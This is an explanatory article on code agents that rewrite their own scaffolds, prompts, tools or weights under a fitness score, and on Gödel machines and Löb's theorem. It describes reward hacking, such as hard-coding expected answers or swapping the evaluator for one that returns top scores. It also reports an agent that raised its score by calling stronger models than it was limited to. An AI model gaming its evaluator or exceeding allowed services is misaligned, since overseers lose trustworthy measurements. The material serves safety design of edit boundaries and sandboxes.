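# Code agents that rewrite themselves under a fitness score: design and risks

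## What self-modifying code agents are and where they come from

A self-modifying code agent is a program that can read, rewrite and rerun its own source code. It writes a changed version of itself, tries that version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change only if the new version performs well enough, usually as measured by a score. Researchers have built working agents of this kind since 2023, most of them to solve programming problems.

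Such an agent has two main parts. The foundation model, a large neural network already trained on text and code, does the reasoning and writes the code. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model. It consists of the prompts (written instructions for the model), the tools the model can call, its memory, and the control flow, which sets the order of steps. In most of these systems, the agent rewrites only its scaffold and the foundation model stays unchanged. The builder has to set an edit boundary, which separates the parts the agent may change from those it may not.

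### A program that works on its own text

It can seem paradoxical that a program should hold its own source as data. A quine, a program that takes no input and prints an exact copy of its own source, brings out the difficulty. A print instruction has to contain the text that it prints. If that text must include the print instruction as well, the program appears to grow forever. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in this quine in the language Python:

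```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the program stores text under the name `s`. The second half prints that text after replacing `%r` with the text itself, in quotation marks, and `%%` with a single `%`. The output matches the program character for character.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computation Q(x, y) that takes a program's text x and some further input y, there is a program p that, given y, produces the same result as Q(p, y). In other words, p carries out Q on its own text. If Q prints x, then p is a quine. If Q prints x with one line replaced, then p prints an edited copy of itself. The proof gives a mechanical procedure for building p from Q, so self-reference poses no logical obstacle.

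The edited copy is not necessarily better than the original. A closely related theorem of Hartley Rogers sets a small limit on improvement. Any mechanical procedure that accepts every program and returns a program for each will leave at least one computing exactly what it computed before, so no single rewriting rule can improve what every program computes.

Agents get their source code by opening and reading their own files on disk. This is cruder than what quines do, and people who write quines count it as cheating.

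The phrase "self-modifying code" is much older than these agents and usually refers more narrowly to a program that overwrites its own instructions in memory while it runs. IBM demonstrated a machine with this ability in 1948. On IBM's later System/360 computers, a routine might begin with an instruction that did nothing. On the first pass, the program replaced that instruction with a jump and opened an input file. Every later pass took the jump and skipped the opening. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language-model agents, presents the technique as an alternative to conditional branching ("if this, then that"). Programmers used it to save memory and time, and they worked out every possible change in advance.

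An agent writes a new version of itself in new files and starts it as a separate run. The old version stays unchanged and remains available for comparison and as a fallback. Nobody has worked out the change beforehand, so the agent needs a test.

### The six-step loop

The systems differ in many details, but most of them repeat the same cycle.

1. Pick a version to start from. Each version that an edit produces is a variant, the chain of edits from the first agent to a given variant is its lineage, and many systems store their variants in an archive.
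2. Diagnose a weakness, usually by going through the records of tasks that the chosen version failed.
3. Edit the source code to remove the weakness.
4. Check that the new variant still runs.
5. Score it. The evaluator, which consists of code and a set of tasks, produces a number called the fitness score.
6. Keep or discard it. The fitness filter is the test that decides whether the variant stays and how likely later edits are to build on it.

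A small edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of its working variants, illustrates these steps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first agent with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating and overwriting files. The second tool could not change part of a file. To change one line of a thousand-line file, the agent had to rewrite the whole file, and a mistake anywhere could damage code unrelated to the task.

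The system picked a variant that already had one improvement to its editor, the ability to view a chosen range of lines. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, received the agent's code together with the log and test results of a failed task. It proposed one general improvement, finer-grained editing, worded like a request that a programmer might file. The agent then rewrote the file that contained its editor. It removed the command for overwriting whole files and added one named `str_replace`, which replaces one given piece of text with another. The new command first counts how often the old text occurs. If it occurs exactly once, the command makes the replacement; otherwise, it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error. The agent also rewrote the tool's description, because the foundation model relies on it for the list of commands it can call.

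The variant then attempted ten programming tasks to check that it could still edit code. It was scored on further tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and solved 40.5% of them. It was added to the archive, and the best agent of the run descends from it.

Another variant in the same run had the same aim but did much worse, scoring 23.3%. Its edit kept the old command and added modes for changing single lines or fragments of text, each with its own list of actions. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the edits started from different versions of the editor and the tests differed in length. The percentages match 81 tasks out of 200 and 14 out of 60, since only strong variants went on to the longer test. Both proposals look reasonable, and it would have been hard to tell from them alone which would work.

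The outcome therefore depends heavily on the score, which can be misleading. An agent can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by writing the expected answers into its own code. Researchers call this reward hacking. A long series of edits can also improve the agent on the evaluator's tasks but on little else, so careful experimenters take a final measurement on held-out tasks, which the search never uses.

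### Early history

The best-known early account of self-improving machines is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He started from a machine already above human level and did not explain how a machine would find changes to make or check that they were improvements.

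Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987), described a more definite procedure. It built on genetic programming, which starts from a population of programs, changes and recombines them at random, scores the results and uses the better ones to produce the next generation. Normally a human writes the rules for making the changes, and those rules stay fixed. Schmidhuber proposed letting the rules evolve too, and then the rules for changing the rules. His reason, given in the abstract, was that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning.

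In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called his own thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. The slides also describe the principle that today's systems follow, in which a framework around the self-modifying code ensures that only useful modifications survive. His later Gödel machine, a theoretical design, applies this principle in its strictest form. It accepts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite serves its utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and that an idealised agent tries to maximise.

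Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray tried evolving programs without a fitness score. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer filled with short programs that copied themselves, with occasional random errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Programs that copied themselves efficiently became common. Parasites soon appeared, which were too short to contain the copying instructions and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Ray had not planned for parasites, but they spread because the simulated world rewarded any way of getting copied. A hand-written fitness score can likewise reward behaviour its author did not intend.

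Genetic improvement, a branch of software engineering, moved the method from toy programs to software in real use. It starts from an existing program, makes small edits to it, runs the old and new versions on the same test inputs, and compares their output and performance. Researchers have used it to fix bugs and to make programs run faster or use less memory or energy. It includes steps three to six of the loop, but the program that makes the edits does not edit itself.

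### What foundation models changed

Random edits were the weak point of this tradition. A slight change to one of the numbers inside a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly, but one wrong character can stop a program from running. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing random edits with edits from a language model. They used a model trained on diffs, which are records of the changes programmers made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message explaining the change. Given a file and a message, the model generates a plausible change.

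Their test used a one-line function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers planted up to five bugs in it, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and asked for a single edit that repaired them all. With random edits, the chance of success fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased. If a random change repairs one bug one time in a hundred, it repairs five together about once in ten billion. Random editing never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 attempts. The language model did fix all five, although it had only 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by today's standards. It had more trouble with the wrong divisor, a different type of bug from the other four, than with the number of bugs.

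The experiment shows that a model trained on human edits can make several changes that only work together. Most useful changes to a real program are like this. The `str_replace` edit, for example, had to change the command list, the checks on file paths, the tool's description and the code that implemented it, all consistently. However, the experiment used only one line of arithmetic, which is much simpler than the design of an agent, and the planted bugs were of a familiar kind.

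Informed edits still fail often. Zhang and colleagues report that only 51.3% of the variants in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench could still edit code. But a success rate near one half makes a search practical, while a rate of one in ten billion does not.

### Better outputs, better code and better ways of improving

People use "self-improving" for three different things, and much confusion about these systems comes from running them together.

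FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, prompt a language model for programs that solve a given problem, score the programs, and use the good ones as starting points for further proposals. *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a related search method, describes AlphaEvolve as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch. The programs improve during a search, but the search procedure stays as people wrote it.

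A self-modifying code agent improves its own code. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from ordinary program synthesis because it rewrites its own implementation as well as writing programs for outside tasks. However, a fixed procedure that the agent could not edit decided what each version should try to improve next.

A system can also change how it improves itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes. Both are in one editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. In the experiments, the agents added features such as persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed, both of which help them choose the next change.

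Rewriting its own source code is a coding task, so a coding agent that gets better at fixing software may well get better at fixing itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not carry over to other domains, since an agent that learns to write better poetry has learned nothing about editing its own code. Even in coding, the link is an assumption until it is tested. The new editor made the agent better at solving tasks, and the agent would use the same editor for its next change to itself. Testing whether it had also become better at improving itself would require comparing the variants it went on to produce with those its parent produced.

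The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement, in which each gain strengthens the capacity to produce further gains. It finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. *Hyperagents* is equally careful about its own results, which were obtained with unchanging foundation models, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that the agents could not edit.

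## Deciding which parts the agent may edit

The builder first decides which parts of the system the agent may edit. Every system has some parts that the agent can't edit. Even an agent that can rewrite all of its own code runs on hardware that someone else set up and works towards an objective that someone else chose.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, order the possible targets of an edit by depth. They write an agent at round t as

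A(t) = (S(t), H(t), θ(t))

where S stands for its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H for its architecture (mainly the control flow) and θ for the weights of its foundation model, the numbers that training adjusts. A new tool matters only on tasks where the agent uses it. A change to the control flow can affect every task, and a change to the weights can affect every answer the model gives. Deeper edits can influence more decisions, but it is harder to trace their effects and to undo them. Two further parts lie outside the agent altogether: the rule that selects the next variant to modify, and the evaluator.

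### A fixed meta agent that writes task agents

In the narrowest arrangement, the program that makes the changes never changes itself. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced one such method, Meta Agent Search, in which a foundation model called the meta agent writes new task agents in code. The meta agent looks through an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one, writes the program and reviews it twice to check that the idea is new. The framework then scores the new agent on validation data, a set of tasks for comparing designs. If the program fails with an error, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.

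The meta agent writes only one function, `forward`, which contains the whole design of the new agent. The framework supplies the basic functions for calling a foundation model, because writing them again for each design would be inefficient. Limiting the meta agent to `forward` is a mild restriction, since the function can in principle contain any program.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces such methods to a short loop:

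1. f ~ Π(· | φ(A))
2. s = eval(f)
3. add (f, s) to A

Here A is the archive, φ picks which earlier agents to show the meta agent, Π is the meta agent, f is the new task agent and s is its score. Only A changes from one round to the next. The meta agent receives more examples as the archive grows, but its own code stays the same, so Meta Agent Search automates agent design without modifying itself.

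### The agent's scaffold, then the meta agent

A wider boundary lets the agent that solves the tasks edit its own scaffold. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, this way in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as a single agent that solves the tasks and edits its own full Python codebase, with no separate meta agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits its own scaffold, but it cannot edit the step that diagnoses its failures. That step uses a fixed prompt containing the official tests, which the agent never sees, and a question about how to improve the agent's coding ability. The wording suits only programming tasks, so Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite the prompt by hand to use the system for judging research papers and designing rewards for robots.

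*Hyperagents* removes this dependence by putting the meta agent inside the boundary. The first meta agent's instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the codebase at a given location. In both the task agent and the meta agent, the system may change:

- prompts and the code that reads the model's output
- tools
- memory and logging
- error handling and control flow
- the number and arrangement of calls to the foundation model, including retries.

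It may not change:

- the evaluator
- the task data
- the foundation model
- the number of iterations in a run
- the rule that selects which variant to modify next.

Zhang and colleagues say they kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They also wanted to isolate the effect of the agents' edits to themselves, which would have been difficult if the selection rule had been changing too. The runs are only loosely comparable, however. Each iteration has a time limit but no limit on calls to the foundation model, so two runs of equal length can use different amounts of computation.

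The agents' code runs in Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. The containers have a restricted workspace, no general network access and limits on memory and processing, so the boundary does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### The selection rule

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agent edit the selection rule. The search began by picking variants at random. From then on, the most recently added agent used its own version of the rule to choose which variants to modify next. They compared this with purely random selection and with their usual handwritten rule, which favours variants that score well and have few children. They ran each method five times and averaged the scores over test tasks in paper review and robot reward design.

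| Selection rule | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then edited by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish an order among the three. The edits themselves are more informative. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each variant's score:

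bonus = w × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the total number of children, n is the number this variant has produced, and w sets the weight of the bonus. Variants with few children get a larger bonus, so the search returns to them. Later edits added more terms, such as rewards for diversity and for recent variants. One rule multiplied w by 1.4 whenever the scores became nearly equal, to make the search explore more.

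The agents rediscovered a textbook method but did not beat a simple rule written by people. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the evolved rules being complex and sensitive to settings.

### The model's weights

Most systems do not let the agent edit its foundation model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, could edit its own weights. The model also had a Python session and its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems.

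The agent could not use ordinary training. The session blocked any code that computed gradients (the calculations that training uses to adjust weights), loaded another model, started a process or used the network. It also blocked edits to the input and output layers, and edits that only rescaled a whole block of weights, since these would act like changing the randomness of the model's answers. The agent reasoned with the same weights throughout a session, and its edits applied only to the version under test.

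In the main experiment, the framework tested each finished edit once on reserved problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit, and it withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit. The unedited model often got stuck in a loop, in one case repeating a sentence 549 times without answering.

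This is a real improvement, but it seems to come mainly from getting the model to finish its answers. The gains did not accumulate across sessions, because each session started from the original weights. Smaller models from the same family did badly with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model broke itself and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

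Fan and colleagues relied on the model to respect one part of the boundary. In a second task, the model had to repair a copy of itself that they had damaged with random numbers, without consulting the undamaged weights. They had not blocked access to the files that held those weights, but they checked the code the model ran and established that it had not opened them. They recommend evaluating every new version that a model makes of itself, for safety as well as performance, and having a person confirm it before use.

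### A trusted runtime around a changeable workspace

Mathematical proof allows an unusually clear boundary around what an agent may edit. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents may rewrite everything in the workspace, which holds the prompts, the tools, the procedure for writing proofs and the code that proposes changes. They may not edit the trusted runtime, which holds everything that determines the score, including Lean, the evaluation code and the management of the task set.

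A new variant first has to show that its code runs and returns output in the expected form. That admits it to the evaluation but earns it no points. A theorem counts as solved only when the runtime has checked the proof with its own copy of Lean, whatever the agent reports. The runtime also guards against faked proofs in several ways:

- It checks the proof against the original theorem and rejects top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem.
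- It rejects `sorry` and `admit`, placeholders for missing parts of a proof.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, so that this code never runs inside the program that does the scoring.
- It reverts or rejects any change to its own files, and records the attempt.

The search ran for 15 generations, with up to three accepted variants in each. One model, deepseek-v4-pro, wrote both the proofs and the edits. The first agent made a single attempt at each proof and could not correct it.

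The set of 76 tasks changed during the search, but only by fixed rules. If the best agent solved more than 30% of the tasks, the runtime retired up to six that every agent of that generation had solved. It replaced each retired task with a harder one if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the tasks at the retired task's level, and otherwise with a new task at the same level. It then ran the best agent on the new set and rescaled later scores to keep them comparable. For example, if that agent solved 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the runtime would multiply later scores by another 1.25 (40/32). By the last generation, the product of these factors had reached 3.17.

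On 244 held-out problems, the first agent solved 12.7% and the best evolved agent 45.1%. In a second run, with a task set that never changed, the best agent solved 32.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the changing tasks helped, but this comparison is weak because they made only one run of each kind. They also tested nine agents from the run with changing tasks and only two from the other, which gave the run with changing tasks more chances of a high result. An agent from the second generation already solved 38.9%, so most of the gain came early. Goedel-Architect, a proof agent designed by people and using a different model, solves 99.2% of the same problems.

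The edits that survived were simple. They had the agents write a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, using tools that checked whether the theorems they cited existed. The boundary ruled out some designs. One variant tried to split theorems into smaller steps with tools that started new processes, which the runtime forbids. Its descendant dropped those tools and solved only 13.2% of the tasks.

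This arrangement works especially well for mathematics because Lean can determine whether a proof is correct. Software tests check only some of a program's behaviour, even when a trusted runtime protects them from tampering.

### Editing a copy or the running program

The builder also has to decide when an edit takes effect. If the system first tests the edit on a copy of the agent, a broken edit wastes only the time spent testing it.

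In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the search time at 1,231 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 512 hours for a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The search produces a single agent for all tasks, which may work better with the tasks and foundation model used in the search than with others.

Gödel Agent edits the running program instead. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe the difference with two formulas. A system with a fixed improvement procedure I changes only its way of solving tasks, π, in response to a score r:

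π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t))

Gödel Agent changes both, guided by a goal g:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g)

The agent's main function calls itself repeatedly. On each call, the foundation model can read the program's current code from memory, measure the program's performance, replace some of the code or start the next round. Python lets a program replace its own functions while it runs, so the next call uses the new code without a restart.

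This gives the agent great freedom. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve the way it prompted the model, the agent replaced that code with an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle.

It also makes mistakes more harmful. In 100 trials on mathematics problems in several languages, performance dropped temporarily in 92% and ended below its starting point in 14%. Another 4% of trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. An error handler prevented many more failures by passing each error message on to the next round, though this can't help once the code that should act on the message has stopped working. Without the handler, final accuracy fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

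The same experiments show that limits on an agent must cover the services it may call as well as the code it may change. Yin and colleagues limited the agent to GPT-3.5 when it scored 64.2%. Without restrictions it reached 90.6%, mainly because it called stronger models such as GPT-4o. A user might welcome the higher score, but it is a poor measure of how good the agent's edits were. For safety, the researchers recommend making changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and setting clear rules to limit their scope.

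Live-SWE-agent changes a running agent more cautiously. It starts with about 100 lines of code and access to a command line, and it writes its own tools while working on a task but keeps its central loop the same. After each step, a short message prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task involving library catalogue records in a special format, the agent wrote a program to display them in readable form. It could hardly have prepared that tool in advance, because the need became clear only during the task.

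On a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the agent solved 62% without making tools and 76% with them. When Xia and colleagues left out the message after each step, it solved 64%. On all 500 problems, the same model improved less, from 70.6% to 75.4%, which is the better estimate of the gain. Live-SWE-agent needs no search beforehand, but nothing tests a tool before the agent relies on it. With GPT-5-Nano, a weaker model, making tools lowered the success rate on the sample from 44% to 14%, because the model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools after each task, which limits the damage from a bad one but means it has to write good ones again.

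Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to adopt a change. Adopting it early makes use of fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows a wider test but delays the benefit. A temporary tool for one task can reasonably be adopted early because its effects end with the task. A change to the improvement procedure affects every later edit, so it makes sense to test it on a copy first.

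The table compares the boundaries of these systems.

| System | Editable | Fixed | What enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | The `forward` function of each new task agent | Meta agent, foundation model, evaluator | The framework, which takes only that function from the meta agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | Diagnosis step, selection rule, foundation model, evaluator | The outer program that runs the search |
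| *Hyperagents*, main experiments | Task agent and meta agent | Selection rule, foundation model, evaluator, task data, number of iterations | Containers with a restricted workspace |
| *Hyperagents*, selection experiment | The same, plus the selection rule | Foundation model, evaluator, task data, number of iterations | Containers with a restricted workspace |
| Lean proof agents | Prompts, tools, proof procedure, code that proposes changes | Lean, evaluation code, rules for changing the tasks | The trusted runtime |
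| Gödel Agent | All of the running program's own code | The scoring that each task supplies | No barrier within the agent's own code |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools for the current task | The central loop, foundation model | The prompt, which asks only for tools |
| Qwen3.5 editing its weights | Most of the weights | Input and output layers, reserved problems | A Python session that refuses forbidden operations, with file access left open |

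### How wide the boundary should be

The argument for letting the agent edit more of itself is that any fixed part can limit its improvement. A fixed meta agent can find only the improvements that its design allows, and adding another agent to improve it doesn't solve the problem, because the new agent is also fixed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by letting the meta agent edit itself, and in their tests a frozen meta agent did much worse. However, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed prompt, which they had rewritten for each domain, performed nearly as well as the self-editing system, and the difference was not significant. A fixed part need not hold a system back if people know the domain well enough to design it, so making that part editable helps most in domains where they lack this knowledge.

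Letting an agent edit more of itself also requires a more capable model. Both the 9-billion-parameter model that destroyed its own accuracy and GPT-5-Nano, with its useless tools, performed worse than they would have without self-editing. The builder can easily check for this by comparing the self-editing agent with an unedited one before letting it edit more of the system.

The evaluator is the part with the strongest case for being off limits to the agent. Suppose a system keeps a new variant b in place of a when U(b) > U(a), where U is the score. This comparison is valid only if U is the same on both sides. If an edit can also replace U with a new function V, the test becomes V(b) > U(a), and an agent can pass it without improving its work by making V return the highest possible score for everything. Even a legitimate change to the evaluator means that new scores can't be compared with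 those of earlier variants, which is why the Lean system runs its best agent again whenever the tasks change.

A fixed evaluator may reward the wrong thing when a task has no fixed right answer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore lets the evaluator change along with the agents. Li and colleagues contrast this with their own work, where they kept the evaluator fixed because a formal proof is either valid or not. For tasks between these extremes, their treatment of the task set offers a compromise in which the tests can become harder as the agents improve, but the agents cannot alter the rules for changing the tests or the final judgement of success.

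## Accepting a change only when it is proved to help

A test score shows how well a variant did on a sample of tasks, whereas a proof could establish that a change will help before it is made, provided the proof's assumptions are true. The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), accepts a change to its code only when it has such a proof. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

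### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs for T time steps. Its memory holds the time, the inputs from its environment, its outputs and its software, p. At the start, p consists of the proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm. The problem solver deals with the environment and may do it badly.

The machine tries to maximise a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its run:

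u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine at time t, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the expected value. The builder can choose a different goal, such as maximizing the worst-case result, as long as it has a formal definition.

The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The builder supplies axioms that describe:

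- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory
- the rewards, and the cost of every computation and output
- the environment, or whatever the builder knows about it
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling
- the initial contents of the memory, including p itself
- the utility function.

The software can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can. The axioms account for the resources used by all computation, including the time spent searching for proofs.

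The searcher tries short programs called proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line and can write a candidate replacement for p, named `switchprog`. A proof technique can add a line only through fixed instructions that insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record what is currently in memory. These instructions cannot produce an invalid line, so the finished proof needs no separate check.

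Every technique w has a starting probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In round i, the searcher runs each technique whose P(w) is at least 1/2^i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 steps in round 10. Short techniques get most of the running time, but every technique eventually runs.

The searcher is looking for a proof of the target theorem:

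u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether the machine runs `switchprog` (1) or continues with p (0). The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When a proof ends with a statement of this form, an instruction named `check` makes sure that t₁ has not yet arrived, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts `switchprog`. The new program may overwrite all of p, but not the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

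### Switching now or searching further

If the switchbit stays at 0, the searcher keeps running and may later find a better replacement for the machine's old program. The target theorem accounts for this possibility.

Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the current program earns 1 point per step. Any rewrite takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The searcher has found program A, which earns 2 points per step. After another 100 steps of searching, it would find program B, which earns 5.

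| Choice | Calculation | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to A, which has no proof searcher | 990 × 2 | 1,980 |
| Keep searching, then switch to B | 100 × 1 + 890 × 5 | 4,550 |
| Switch to a version of A that keeps the searcher, then to B | 100 × 2 + 880 × 5 | 4,600 |

Switching to plain A would double the machine's income, but the target theorem is false for it because waiting earns more. The theorem is true for the version of A that keeps the searcher. If finding B took 800 steps, waiting would earn only 1,750 points (800 × 1 + 190 × 5), so switching to plain A would be better.

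Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers the general case, assuming a formal utility function and axioms that do not lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, if the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Waiting includes everything the searcher would go on to find, so a proof that switching is better already accounts for those later alternatives. The machine therefore never accepts a small gain that prevents a larger one later. The same proof also covers the rewrite's effects on later rewrites, so the machine needs no second system to supervise its improvements.

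A rewrite is "optimal" only compared with what this searcher, using these axioms, would have found later. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough to ensure that a rewrite helps in reality. They must be true, because a false axiom about the environment can be consistent with all the others and let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite helps.

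### Why nobody has built one in full

Writing true axioms for the hardware is feasible because engineers know exactly what each instruction does, but writing them for the environment is much harder. Bas Steunebrink, who worked with Schmidhuber on implementing Gödel machines, told the Future of Life Institute that designers cannot describe the environment accurately or foresee every environment an agent will meet. A proof may no longer apply once something unforeseen happens.

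Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by putting it into the axioms as probabilities and proving statements about expected reward. Bill Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the starting probabilities are arbitrary assumptions, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right, since a conclusion about the world is only as reliable as its premises. The agent's own code is different because the agent can read all of it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but consider it a natural one for reasoning about the source code of future versions.

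Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. If a technique w with probability P(w) finds a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most on the order of f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) stays the same as problems get harder, so it can be ignored in theory, but it can be enormous. With ten equally likely instructions, a 30-instruction technique has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that technique alone. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof that allows this.

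Finally, few useful edits can be proved to help. In an example where proof is possible, Schmidhuber describes an initial program that begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, although repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. In richer environments, the machine has to prove an upper limit on the value of waiting, which depends on everything the searcher might still find. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, doubts that the search would ever end if no program can compute the best strategy, or if the axioms are too weak to prove which strategy is best.

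Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. People regularly adopt changes based on evidence without proof, which weakens his argument that they are no better off because they cannot do much without a proof either. The `str_replace` edit helped the Darwin Gödel Machine although nobody had proved that it would.

Steunebrink discussed the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of self-improving AI. He said that work at the time focused on giving a running program a full description of the extremely simple rules by which the system executes it. He expected this to be a new challenge for automated theorem provers, because the proofs would be about code that is running at the time, contains the prover itself and has limited resources.

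Theorem provers have improved greatly since then. In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, some of them within weeks. This greatly weakens the objection, which Schmidhuber often heard, that machines could not prove anything difficult without human help. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and most claims that an edit is useful lack one. A programmer could state and prove that the `str_replace` command changes a file only if the old text occurs exactly once. To state that the agent will fix more bugs, the programmer would need a formal description of the bugs people will report and of how a foundation model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool.

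Faster proving therefore helps most with edits whose effects stay inside the code. An agent could prove that a faster routine returns the same results as the old one, or that a rewrite leaves a permission check in place. The builder still has to test the agent to find out whether it has become better at its work. Faster proving also doesn't remove a logical limit on what a machine can prove about itself.

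### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in a formal system T and is considering a successor that would do the same. To approve the successor, the agent must establish that any action T proves to be good is in fact good. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that the agent cannot do this in general. The paper named this problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem is behind it. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

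Let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem applies to any standard formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can also prove P. The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as a quine does, and is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then P".

1. By the construction of ψ, T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P).
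2. A proof of ψ would therefore give a proof of □ψ → P. It would also give a proof of □ψ, because T can check a proof and confirm that it exists. These two together give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combined with step 2, this means that T proves □ψ → P.
4. The statement □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check the proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ. Step 3 then gives a proof of P.

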